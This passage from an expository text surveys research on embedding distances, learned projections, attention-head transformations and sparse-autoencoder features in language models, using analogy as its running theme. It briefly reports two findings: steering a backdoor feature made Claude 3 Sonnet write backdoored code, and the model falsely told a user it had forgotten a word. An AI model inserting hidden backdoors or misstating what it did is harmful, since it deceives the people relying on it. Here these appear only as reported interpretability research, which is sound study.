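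Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the models' answers depend on these directions, which correlations cannot show. They added one scale's direction to a word's hidden state and asked the model to describe the word on a different scale. For example, pushing *piano* towards *beautiful* tends to make the model call it *soft*. The size of these side effects followed the cosine between the two scales. Both the side effects and the effects on the intended scale were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model.

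The evidence so far suggests that making these overlapping directions more independent before projection weakens the match with human ratings. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, projected the vectors with which the Gemma-3 models begin processing each word, and found correlations of .3 to .7 with ratings from the same survey. Whitening the space, as Park and colleagues had proposed, lowered the average correlation by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that whitening removes variation that the scales share and that human ratings draw on.

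### Directions learned from people's judgements

Antonyms are a crude way to specify a direction. In one example from *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024), the line from words meaning "small" to words meaning "large" placed the ant as the third largest of 13 animals, after the mammoth and the whale. Erk and Apidianaki used Grand's ratings to find better directions. They learned each direction from some of the words in a category and tested it on the others.

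| Source of the direction | Share of pairs in the right order (GloVe) |
|---|---|
| Antonyms only | 64% |
| Human ratings only | 54% |
| Antonyms and human ratings | 80% |

Directions fitted to ratings alone did little better than guessing because there were too few ratings to determine them. Most categories had about 50 words, while a direction in GloVe has 300 adjustable numbers, so some direction will almost always fit all the ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by scrambling the ratings among the words, and they still found a perfect fit every time. This is a practical case of the earlier argument that a free choice of direction can produce any distance. The problem matters to any projection model, because a good fit to the words used to choose a direction is no evidence that the direction captures the rated feature.

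The 80% is also inflated because it includes comparisons between new words and the training words, whose ratings the method had already used. A method that fits the training words well can place every new word exactly in the middle of the scale and still get about three quarters of those comparisons right. Mean squared error is a better guide. It was typically 0.7, compared with about 1 for guessing the average for every word. So adding human ratings helped with new words but left most of the variation unexplained. It helped most where antonyms had failed, and made almost no difference to easy cases such as names by gender.

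All these studies concern ratings on a named scale. For the choice between raw distance and projection, a more direct test is to predict people's judgements of overall similarity. Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, did this with ratings of pairs of words in eight categories, such as furniture and birds. They compared the full GloVe vectors with vectors that kept only some of the 300 dimensions. Their procedure has three steps:

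1. Remove each dimension in turn and record how much worse the vectors then predict the human ratings.
2. Starting from nothing, put the dimensions back in order of importance, and measure the fit after each one.
3. Keep the set that gave the best fit.

To test a set, they left each word in turn out of the whole procedure and predicted its similarity to the other words in the category.

| Category | Correlation, all 300 dimensions | Correlation, selected dimensions | Average number kept |
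|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | .46 | .63 | 121 |
| Clothing | .37 | .52 | 84 |
| Vegetables | .30 | .45 | 58 |
| Sports | .40 | .52 | 101 |
| Vehicles | .66 | .74 | 131 |
| Fruit | .38 | .42 | 88 |
| Birds | .20 | .37 | 58 |
| Professions | .45 | .57 | 102 |

The gain was statistically significant in every category except fruit. This is the cleanest evidence here against raw distance, because both columns use the same vectors, people and judgements, and the test words played no part in the selection. No dimension was retained in more than six of the eight categories, which suggests that people weight different features in different categories.

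The evidence for that last inference is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Each category had only 20 to 30 words, and many different subsets of 300 dimensions might predict their similarities about equally well, so two categories could end up with different subsets by chance. A better test would apply the dimensions chosen for furniture to birds. If the weights really differ, those dimensions should predict similarities between birds less well than the dimensions chosen for birds. Even if the difference is real, the selected dimensions stay the same for every pair within a category, so they define just another fixed distance for that category.

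Learned projections have also outperformed cosine similarity on contextual vectors. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), people sorted cards showing 30 examples of spatial prepositions. Plain cosine similarity did not match their sorting well, but a learned projection onto five dimensions reached a rank correlation of .78. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fits 1,792 weights, one per image dimension, to each person's judgements, so Goodman's pilot and passenger could each have their own distance measure.

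The more freely a projection can adapt, the less we can infer about the original vectors from its success. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this problem with 20 vision models and 4.5 million judgements in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. They first fitted a linear transformation to each model's vectors to predict the judgements as well as possible. They then used one transformed model to generate artificial answers that were about as inconsistent as human ones. Finally, they fitted new transformations for all 20 models to those answers and checked which model predicted them best.

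The comparison correctly identified the model that had produced the data less than 80% of the time, even with millions of artificial answers. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, but the errors were systematic, and some models tended to be selected for data that others had produced. People's judgements may therefore fit a projection of some vectors very well even if their minds use quite different representations. The simulations involved pictures, but the same fitting method is common with word vectors.

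### The concept and token transformations

One can look for projections that a language model already contains instead of fitting one to human judgements. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found two in the attention heads of Llama-2-7b.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position, and two matrices determine what it copies. The value matrix V reduces a token's hidden state from 4,096 numbers in this model to 128. The output matrix O turns those 128 numbers back into 4,096, and the head adds the result to the current hidden state. The product OV therefore acts as a filter, because the head cannot pass on information that V discards.

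The filters of interest belong to heads that copy words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had separated heads that copy meanings from heads that copy exact tokens. They gave the model a series of random tokens followed by a word or name that takes several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which the model splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. They then repeated the series, stopping just before the word. They took one head's output at that point and inserted it into a second run, in which other tokens replaced the first copy of the series. If the probability of *ax*, the token after next, went up, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called such heads concept heads. To find token heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and looked for a rise in the probability of the next token.

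Few heads ranked near the top of both lists. Disabling the top concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left its copying of nonsense intact. Disabling the top token heads had the reverse effect. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and gave the model a sentence to copy, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

For the analogies, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up the filters of the 80 top-ranked concept heads:

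$$L=\sum_{h\in\text{concept heads}} O_h V_h$$

To complete "Greece is to Athens as China is to what?", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and run the model on each phrase separately.
2. Take the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
3. Multiply each hidden state by L.
4. Subtract the result for *Greece* from the result for *Athens*, and add the result for *China*.
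5. Find the nearest word among all the transformed words in the task. Here it is *Beijing*.

On country-and-capital questions, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time after the transformation. The 80% is close to the model's own accuracy when it answers such questions after five worked examples.

It is easy to misread what the transformation does. Because L is a matrix, transforming the words and then doing the arithmetic gives the same result as doing the arithmetic first:

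$$L\,\text{Athens}-L\,\text{Greece}+L\,\text{China}=L(\text{Athens}-\text{Greece}+\text{China})$$

So the transformation changes which word is nearest to the result of the subtraction, but doesn't improve the subtraction itself. Straight-line distance after the transformation is the weighted distance from the geometric arguments, with W = LᵀL. The parallelogram rule and the projection model therefore don't compete here, since the rule supplies the target point and the model supplies the measure of closeness.

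The same arithmetic works for spelling, as in going from *code* and *coding* to *dance* and *dancing*, but the transformation has to come from the token heads. On the project's web page, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on such questions, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states. Plural nouns worked with either transformation, but plural verbs, as in *search* and *searches*, worked only with the token heads, possibly because the ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning.

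As a control, Feucht and colleagues summed the filters of all the attention heads in the model. This did worse than the better of the two selected sets on most tasks, except those on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. So the gain doesn't come just from passing hidden states through some attention weights. A random set of 80 heads would have been a closer control.

This test was easier than the usual test of word vectors in that candidate answers came only from the words in the task, which are far fewer than a full vocabulary. But the three given words remained among the candidates, which made the test harder and had made the rule fail in Linzen's test of word2vec. Many of the errors here were also given words, but after the transformation *Beijing* usually ranked above *China*.

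The word "subspace" in the title also needs qualifying. A single head's filter keeps at most 128 independent directions, but 80 heads have room for 80 × 128 = 10,240, more than enough to cover all 4,096 directions in the space. The summed transformation does keep all 4,096, so strictly speaking it reweights the space without projecting it. To find out how many directions the analogies need, Feucht and colleagues kept only those that the transformation magnifies most. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total, so in practice the transformation comes close to a projection.

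It does not work for every relation. Opposites fail because if adding a vector v to *possible* gives *impossible*, adding v again must lead back to *possible*. This requires 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. Relations in which many words share one answer, such as a word and its first letter, also did badly, as did some that may be too complex for a single offset, such as a state and its national parks. Without the opening phrase, currencies were much harder to match, perhaps because *real* then looks like an adjective, but the best-known capitals were slightly easier.

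All the analogy results come from one model, released in 2023. But the earlier study also found concept and token heads in three other models of similar size, though the two types were less clearly divided in one of them.

### Distractor directions

Feucht and colleagues attribute the poor results on raw hidden states to interference from irrelevant information. A vector for *boat* has to record that the word starts with *b* and is a singular noun, as well as that boats float. Liu and colleagues' weak results for language models fit this explanation, because they came from unprojected hidden states. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) identified one source of such interference.

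They first searched for parallelograms among the features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, and found mostly noise. To find out why, they used the hidden states of single words in the model's early layers to compute the offsets between words in known relations, such as a country and its capital. The offsets were far from parallel. In the earliest layer, they varied most along a direction that corresponded mainly to the difference in length between the two words.

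Letter counts show how a feature irrelevant to an analogy can make the offsets of its pairs differ. *Austria* has 7 letters and *Vienna* 6, while *Switzerland* has 11 and *Bern* 4. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector has an invented value of 0 for countries and 4 for capitals, and the second is the number of letters. The offset from *Austria* to *Vienna* is then (4, −1), and the offset from *Switzerland* to *Bern* is (4, −7).

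| Distance from *Vienna* − *Austria* + *Switzerland* | With word length | Without word length |
|---|---|---|
| To *Bern* | 6 | 0 |
| To *Switzerland* | 4.1 | 4 |

With word length included, *Switzerland* lies closer to the target than the right answer, *Bern*. Without it, *Bern* is closer. (Neither coordinate records which country a capital belongs to, so the example can't show why *Bern* should beat *Vienna*.)

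Li and colleagues call word length a distractor feature, and they removed such features with linear discriminant analysis. This method starts from items that someone has already sorted into groups. Here the items are offsets, and each group holds the offsets for one relation. The method then looks for directions v that make the following ratio large:

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}$$

S_B measures how far apart the averages of the groups lie, and S_W measures how much the offsets vary within each group. Word length varies a lot among pairs of countries and capitals, so it makes the denominator large and drops out. A direction along which all those pairs change by the same amount, while other relations change by a different amount, stays in. After projection onto the best directions, the offsets for each relation formed much tighter groups, and quadruplets such as *Austria*, *Vienna*,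 *Switzerland* and *Bern* came much closer to parallelograms or trapezoids. (In a trapezoid the two offsets are parallel but differ in length.)

Some of this improvement comes from the method itself, which is given each pair's relation and selects directions that make offsets with the same label look alike. Each hidden state in Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 numbers, so with few enough word pairs the method could form tight groups even from random labels, much as Erk and Apidianaki fitted scrambled ratings. Choosing the directions using some pairs and measuring the parallelograms on others would address this problem, but Li and colleagues report no such test here. They did hold out 20% of their data elsewhere in the paper, but for an analysis of whether features that occur together in documents also lie close together.

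The improvement doesn't seem to be entirely an artefact, because the relations were easier to separate at layer 12, in the middle of the network, where one would expect the model to represent meanings more than spellings. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so overfitting alone would not obviously favour the middle layers. But this evidence is indirect, and a test on new word pairs would be much stronger. A stricter test would leave out a whole relation, for example by choosing the directions from capitals and plurals and testing them on *king* and *queen*.

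Whether a feature is a distractor also depends on the question. Word length is irrelevant to a question about capitals but essential to one about which words fit a crossword. In Feucht's results, the spelling information that spoils the arithmetic for capitals makes it work for *dancing*. A large shared source of variation is not necessarily a distractor either, since whitening removed such variation from Gemma-3's vectors and made them worse at predicting human ratings.

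### Who chooses the subspace

In almost every study so far, an experimenter or a label supplied the relevant features:

| Method | Information used to choose the directions | Test on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic projection | Antonyms for a feature that the experimenter names | Yes, since the method uses no ratings |
| Fitting or pruning | Human judgements of other words | Yes, on words left out of the fitting |
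| Discriminant analysis | The relation that each word pair belongs to | None reported |
| Concept and token transformations | Which heads help to copy words | Yes, since the analogies played no part in ranking the heads |

These methods therefore show what a projection can achieve once the right features are known. They do not answer the circularity objection, because someone who hears a moneylender called a shark has no list of antonyms or label identifying preying as the basis of the comparison.

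The attention heads are the most promising exception. Feucht and colleagues ranked them by their effect on copying, without using any analogies or relation labels, so the jump from 47% to 80% can't be built into the method, as some of Li's improvement is. The model also developed these heads while training to predict text. Their weights therefore supply two of the things a projection model needs, candidate directions and a scale for them.

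The experimenters tried two transformations on each task and reported which worked, so the results don't supply a rule for choosing between them. The experimenters also chose the opening phrase for each task, and "She travelled to" already indicates that the next word is a place. Someone with a new analogy would have to know whether it concerned meaning or spelling before using either transformation.

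The choice of transformation is also very coarse. The same concept transformation is used for capitals, currencies and family relations, so for questions of meaning it is one fixed W, which gives a better distance by filtering out spelling. It does not give preying more weight than fins. The shark, the dolphin and the moneylender all differ in meaning, so a filter that keeps meaning as a whole gives no reason to expect the moneylender to end up closer to the shark.

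A language model may nevertheless make the coarse choice by itself. Both kinds of head are present whenever the model runs, and experiments by Feucht and colleagues that disabled them indicate that translation depends on one kind and copying nonsense on the other. No experimenter specifies which kind to use, so the input text must select which heads affect the answer before the model produces it. However, this selection is between what a word means and how it is written, and the arithmetic on *Athens* and *Beijing* took place outside the model, so these experiments don't establish that the model uses either transformation to solve an analogy.

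## Features found inside language models

To match a moneylender with a shark, a language model needs a feature more specific than meaning or spelling, such as one for preying. Many researchers believe that language models contain a very large number of such features, and since 2023 they have been able to extract them without specifying them in advance.

### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, and that a hidden state extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would have room for only 4,096 concepts, far fewer than a language model's output can cover.

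The superposition hypothesis adds that networks fit in extra features by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The cost is interference, because projecting a hidden state onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and can have either sign. If k other features are active with a strength of 1 each, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to

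$$\sqrt{k}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{64}$$

With 100 other features active, this is about 0.16, well below a feature's strength of 1. With 4,096 active, it is 1, and the network could no longer detect whether the feature was present. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Superposition would also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If word vectors also hold features in superposition, the study that pruned GloVe's 300 dimensions used an imprecise method, because dropping one number from every vector removes a small part of many features and may not remove any of them completely.

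### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder has two parts, and training adjusts both together:

1. The encoder takes a hidden state x and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Each strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with negative results set to zero: fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ).
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b, to get a reconstruction x̂.
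3. Training looks for weights and directions that make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of hidden states:

$$|x-\hat{x}|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,|d_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length |dᵢ| because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

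An invented example with five features in only four dimensions shows what the penalty does.

| Feature | Direction | Strength for *moneylender* | Strength for *shark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preys on others | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Handles money | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Lives in the sea | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Has fins | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Is a person | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 0 |

The hidden state for *moneylender* is a sum of three features:

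$$6\,(1,0,0,0)+4\,(0,1,0,0)+2\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=(7,5,1,1)$$

The same four numbers also equal 7 of preying, 5 of money, 1 of sea and 1 of fins. Both versions reproduce the numbers exactly, but the strengths add up to 12 in the three-feature version and 14 in this one, so the three-feature version has the lower penalty. Projecting the state onto the preying direction would give 7 instead of 6 because of interference from "is a person", which the encoder's weights have to correct for.

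As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. For a single feature whose true strength is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest when the estimate f equals a − λ/2. Newer autoencoders often limit the number of active features more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses some that set any strength below a learned threshold to zero and others that keep only the k largest strengths.

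Nobody specifies what the features should mean. After training, people or another language model look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label for it.

The decomposition also shows what raw distance measures. If x and y are two hidden states, then apart from the constant vector, their inner product is

$$x\cdot y=\sum_i\sum_j f_i(x)\,f_j(y)\;d_i\cdot d_j$$

When the directions are nearly perpendicular, most of this total comes from the features that x and y share. For the moneylender and the shark, the total is 50, with 36 from preying and 14 from interference. Real hidden states have many more active features. If two states each had 300 equally strong features and shared only one, their cosine would be about 1/300, ignoring interference, and raw distance would barely reflect the match. Compared only on the shared feature, they would be identical. This difference is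 the research's argument for projection, which holds only if models use the same feature for the same abstract property in very different contexts.

### Hidden cameras and broken code

By 2024 the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic had released that March. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on hidden states from the model's middle layer. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features on average were active on any one token.

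One of these features is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It is also active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so its training can't have created the link between backdoors and pictures of cameras. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to a high value, the model wrote code containing a backdoor.

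This looks like the kind of match that an analogy needs, though the evidence has gaps. The pictures show that the feature can respond to hidden devices, but not how often it fails to, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that this was hard to measure. The intervention involved code, so it doesn't show that the model treats a hidden camera as if it were a backdoor. The interpretation also depends on how the feature is labelled, because if it stands for concealed access of any kind, a hidden camera is an ordinary example of it. That would fit Glucksberg's view of metaphor, in which *shark* names a category of predatory creatures, except that here the category exists before anyone makes the comparison.

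Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in code more carefully. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions. It also responded to division by zero and other faults without a misspelling. The feature therefore seems to track whether code will fail rather than what the text looks like. When they forced the feature's activation up, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they forced it down on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

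Another feature responds to the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on the name *bar* if the code defines *bar* as adding its two inputs, but not if *bar* multiplies them. It is also active when *bar* only calls another function that adds. Forcing the feature on made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. This is useful evidence in the dispute with structure-mapping because the word *bar* has nothing to do with addition, so the feature depends on how the name relates to a definition elsewhere in the text. A feature of one token can therefore record a relation, but earlier layers must have computed that relation before any projection could use it.

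### Distances between features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also examines which features lie near one another. Around a feature for inner conflict, one region is about balancing trade-offs, and next to it is another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie further from these two. In its public summary of the research, Anthropic lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" among the neighbours. Anthropic suggests that this arrangement of features "might be the origin of Claude's excellent ability to make analogies".

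These neighbours don't support projection over distance. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine between whole feature directions, which is a raw distance applied to features instead of things. If this distance explained the language model's analogies, that would support the distance model.

Closeness between features seems to mix association with likeness, much as closeness between words does. The features near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. All of these have to do with San Francisco, but an earthquake is not like a bridge in any respect that matters here. Features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are better candidates for an analogy with the bridge, yet they lie further away. Similarly, a group of features about immunity in law and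 social life lies near the immunology feature but well apart from the medical features.

### The same feature across languages and drawings

Later research has found more features that become active in dissimilar contexts, mostly in different languages. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The feature for oppositeness is especially interesting because vector arithmetic fails on opposites.

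Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. Using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, they also found highly similar features across languages, followed by a stage of decoding into a particular language.

The sharing of features across languages has limits. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own script activates a largely different set of language-associated features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also emphasizes script. These results concern features tied to particular languages, so they are compatible with shared features for meaning. But they show that changing how a text looks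 can alter many of the active features even when the language stays the same.

Translations are also an easy case, since *small* and *petit* mean the same thing. Drawings made of text are further from ordinary words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face made from keyboard characters, and on the eyes of a face in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The researchers had removed the comments from the code, so these could not have identified the eyes.

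This feature is relevant to analogy because it depends on context. An @ sign activates it only after enough of a face has appeared, and a circle in the code activates it only after a larger circle for the head. In a more complex drawing of a dog, moving the curves that form the mouth away from the eyes made a feature for mouths most active on the dog's red collar. The model seems to identify parts partly by their place in the whole, which fits structure-mapping, and then to represent the result as a feature. This also resembles the result of the comb experiment, in which students saw three or four prongs on the same comb depending on the drawing next to it.

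Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. The tests mostly involved concrete things such as eyes, cats and bicycle wheels, and the researchers had not investigated what activates the features. A feature that links drawn eyes to written mentions of eyes is quite different from one that links moneylenders to sharks.

### Comparing documents by chosen features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of whether selecting features improves comparison. They fed documents to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features from a dictionary of 65,536 were active at one layer. For each feature, they kept its highest strength anywhere in the document. Each document thus became a list of 65,536 strengths, most of them zero. Nearly all the features have a label.

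To search for documents with a given property, the researchers found features whose labels resembled the query, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones and rank the rest. Each document's score was a weighted sum of how strongly it activated those features. This is a projection followed by a comparison, with the query determining the weights.

They tested it on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, such as whether a model responds that it lacks information or whether a story contains a character with memory loss. A language model judged which texts matched each query. The baselines included embeddings from OpenAI and Google, an embedding model that accepts instructions, and a keyword search. The strongest baseline used a language model to write phrases likely to occur in a matching text, then used OpenAI's embeddings to find texts near those phrases.

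The scores below are mean average precision, the mean of the average precision scores for each query. To compute a query's score, take the fraction of results that are relevant from the top of the ranking down to each relevant text, then average these fractions. If a query has two relevant texts, ranked first and third, its score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

| Collection | OpenAI embeddings with added phrases | Selected features | Both combined |
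|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning by a model | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The selected features did better than this baseline on four of the six collections, though only slightly on biology abstracts. Combining the two rankings scored highest on five. The average scores were 0.416 for the baseline, 0.438 for the features and 0.492 for the combination, so each method evidently finds texts that the other misses.

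Jiang and colleagues compared plain embeddings with features in a search for responses in which a model had become stuck repeating itself. The embeddings returned texts about models and repetition, such as an explanation of how a chatbot's memory can become corrupted. The features returned texts that repeated themselves, including one that kept repeating a French phrase about fear. An ordinary embedding places a text near others on the same topic, whereas a feature can respond to a property of the text that isn't stated in it.

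They also grouped documents by similarity. Here they ignored the strengths and recorded only which features each document had. If A and B are the features of two documents, their similarity is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Any two types in the ugly duckling example were one-third alike by this measure. That result does not hold for the dictionary because it contains a small, uneven selection of the possible predicates.

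Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. So did an embedding model instructed to group them by style of reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written. One group contained procedures with words such as "First" and "Then", and another contained explanations with "so" and "since". In the ordinary embedding space, the members of these new groups were hardly closer together than randomly chosen solutions. The new groups were 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than random, compared with 16 to 46 for the groups made from the ordinary embeddings.

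Selecting features does not always produce clear groups. Jiang and colleagues first grouped film descriptions using all the features, and the groups reflected how the descriptions began. Selecting features about characters gave different groups, such as stories about an unlikely pair. But a language model given only descriptions of the five new groups assigned an average of about 40% of the films to the right group, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. The average was 64% for groups made with an instruction-tuned embedding, which still grouped the films mostly by genre.

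The method also failed to recover known categories of sentiment and emotion in tweets, as did the ordinary embeddings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the reason is an uneven distribution of features. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the comparison will separate kinds of sadness more sharply than it separates sadness from surprise. So a dictionary limits which features can be compared, but the number it has for each subject still weights the comparison. The invented shark example had the same problem, when using seven predatory traits instead of one brought the moneylender closer to the shark.

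These results give some support to projection over distance, but less clearly than the pruning of GloVe vectors does. The two methods compared in the retrieval test used different models, trained for different purposes, so the gain may not come from selection alone. Retrieval also worked better on texts similar to those the autoencoder was trained on. Putting almost all the weight on the single most relevant feature gave poor results on every collection, and using a group of overlapping features worked better. This is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, in which one abstract property corresponds to one feature.

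As with semantic projection, the basis for comparison came from outside, here from the query. The first step in choosing features also relied on ordinary embedding distance between the query and the labels.

### Active features and important ones

*Scaling Monosemanticity* contains some evidence that a model can pick out the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany. The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effects, and the California feature was the 97th most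 active.

When the model instead had to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers mattered most, followed by those for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Both sentences involved the same man and career, but different features mattered because the question was different.

This is close to what the projection model requires, because no experimenter told the model which features to use. It also suggests that a feature's salience differs from its strength in the hidden state, so a list of strengths would not reveal the weights. Templeton and colleagues say that they partly cherry-picked the example and that other prompts gave less interesting results. Recalling a fact about a basketball player also doesn't require comparing two things.

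### Are these the model's own features?

All of this assumes that an autoencoder's dictionary corresponds to something in the model. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact, but they took no position.

A larger dictionary can split one concept into more features. Claude 3 Sonnet's hidden states yielded one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Two texts about the city might therefore share a feature in the small dictionary and none in the large one, even though the model is the same. Anthropic acknowledges in *Circuits Updates* that the autoencoder's starting weights also affect which features it learns. These are good reasons not to treat the number of shared features as a measure of similarity in the model.

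A defender of comparison by features can reply that the eleven features are related because they point in similar directions. This is a reasonable answer, but it uses the distance between features to defend comparison by features. Some evidence also suggests that features are more than a product of one training run. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary for several language models.

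Interventions provide better support. Researchers label a feature from texts in which it is active, then force it on in texts where it isn't, and the model's behaviour usually changes as the label predicts. Bricken and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for using an autoencoder, which is a simple method. A more powerful method might extract features that the network itself can't read, whereas an autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. However, forcing a feature to five or ten times its normal maximum, as Templeton and colleagues often did, may have effects that its ordinary values don't.

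Some properties may not fit on a line. The months form a circle in word vectors, and an autoencoder might cover it with twelve features, one for each month. The directions for January and February would then be 30° apart, with a cosine of 0.87, while January and July would point in opposite directions. But if each month activates only its own feature, January shares no active features with either February or July. *Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that multidimensional features are quite plausible. This counts against dictionaries of single directions more than against projection, which can keep the whole plane containing the circle.

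Like any list of one-place features, a plain list also has trouble recording roles, so "the moneylender ruined the borrower" and its reverse may get almost the same list. The features for eyes and for addition show that a feature can depend on its surroundings, so some feature might mark the victim. But the dictionary may not contain one, and Jiang and colleagues take each feature's maximum over all tokens, which discards which word the feature belonged to. The features' directions are also arranged relative to one another, and Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms in that arrangement.

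Every dictionary also leaves part of the hidden state unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Information about the other boroughs may lie in the unexplained part or in combinations of features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

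Labels add another source of error. Someone who had seen only the misspelt variable might have labelled the code feature "typos", which would leave out other things the feature responds to and include typos it doesn't respond to. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* describes the reliability of automatic labels as an open concern. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes an account based on the model's weights, which would depend less on the choice of example texts. In Jiang's method, the label determines whether the search uses the feature, so a bad label directly harms the search. A model doesn't need labels to use its own features, so labelling errors affect what researchers can conclude, not how the model compares things.

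### Features that nobody listed

Semantic projection needs someone to name a feature and supply antonyms for it. An autoencoder finds features without either, including some that researchers weren't looking for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't do so. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised that feature's activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They write that they might not have predicted this feature's involvement.

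They also compared dictionary features with directions found by subtraction, much as in semantic projection. For each feature, they took the same few examples that had led them to it and subtracted the hidden states without the property from those with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of the directions did not change the model's behaviour as expected. They acknowledge that more examples might have helped.

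Researchers who name a feature in advance can also name the wrong one. Those who studied a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for features that recorded whether each square held a black or a white piece. The network instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

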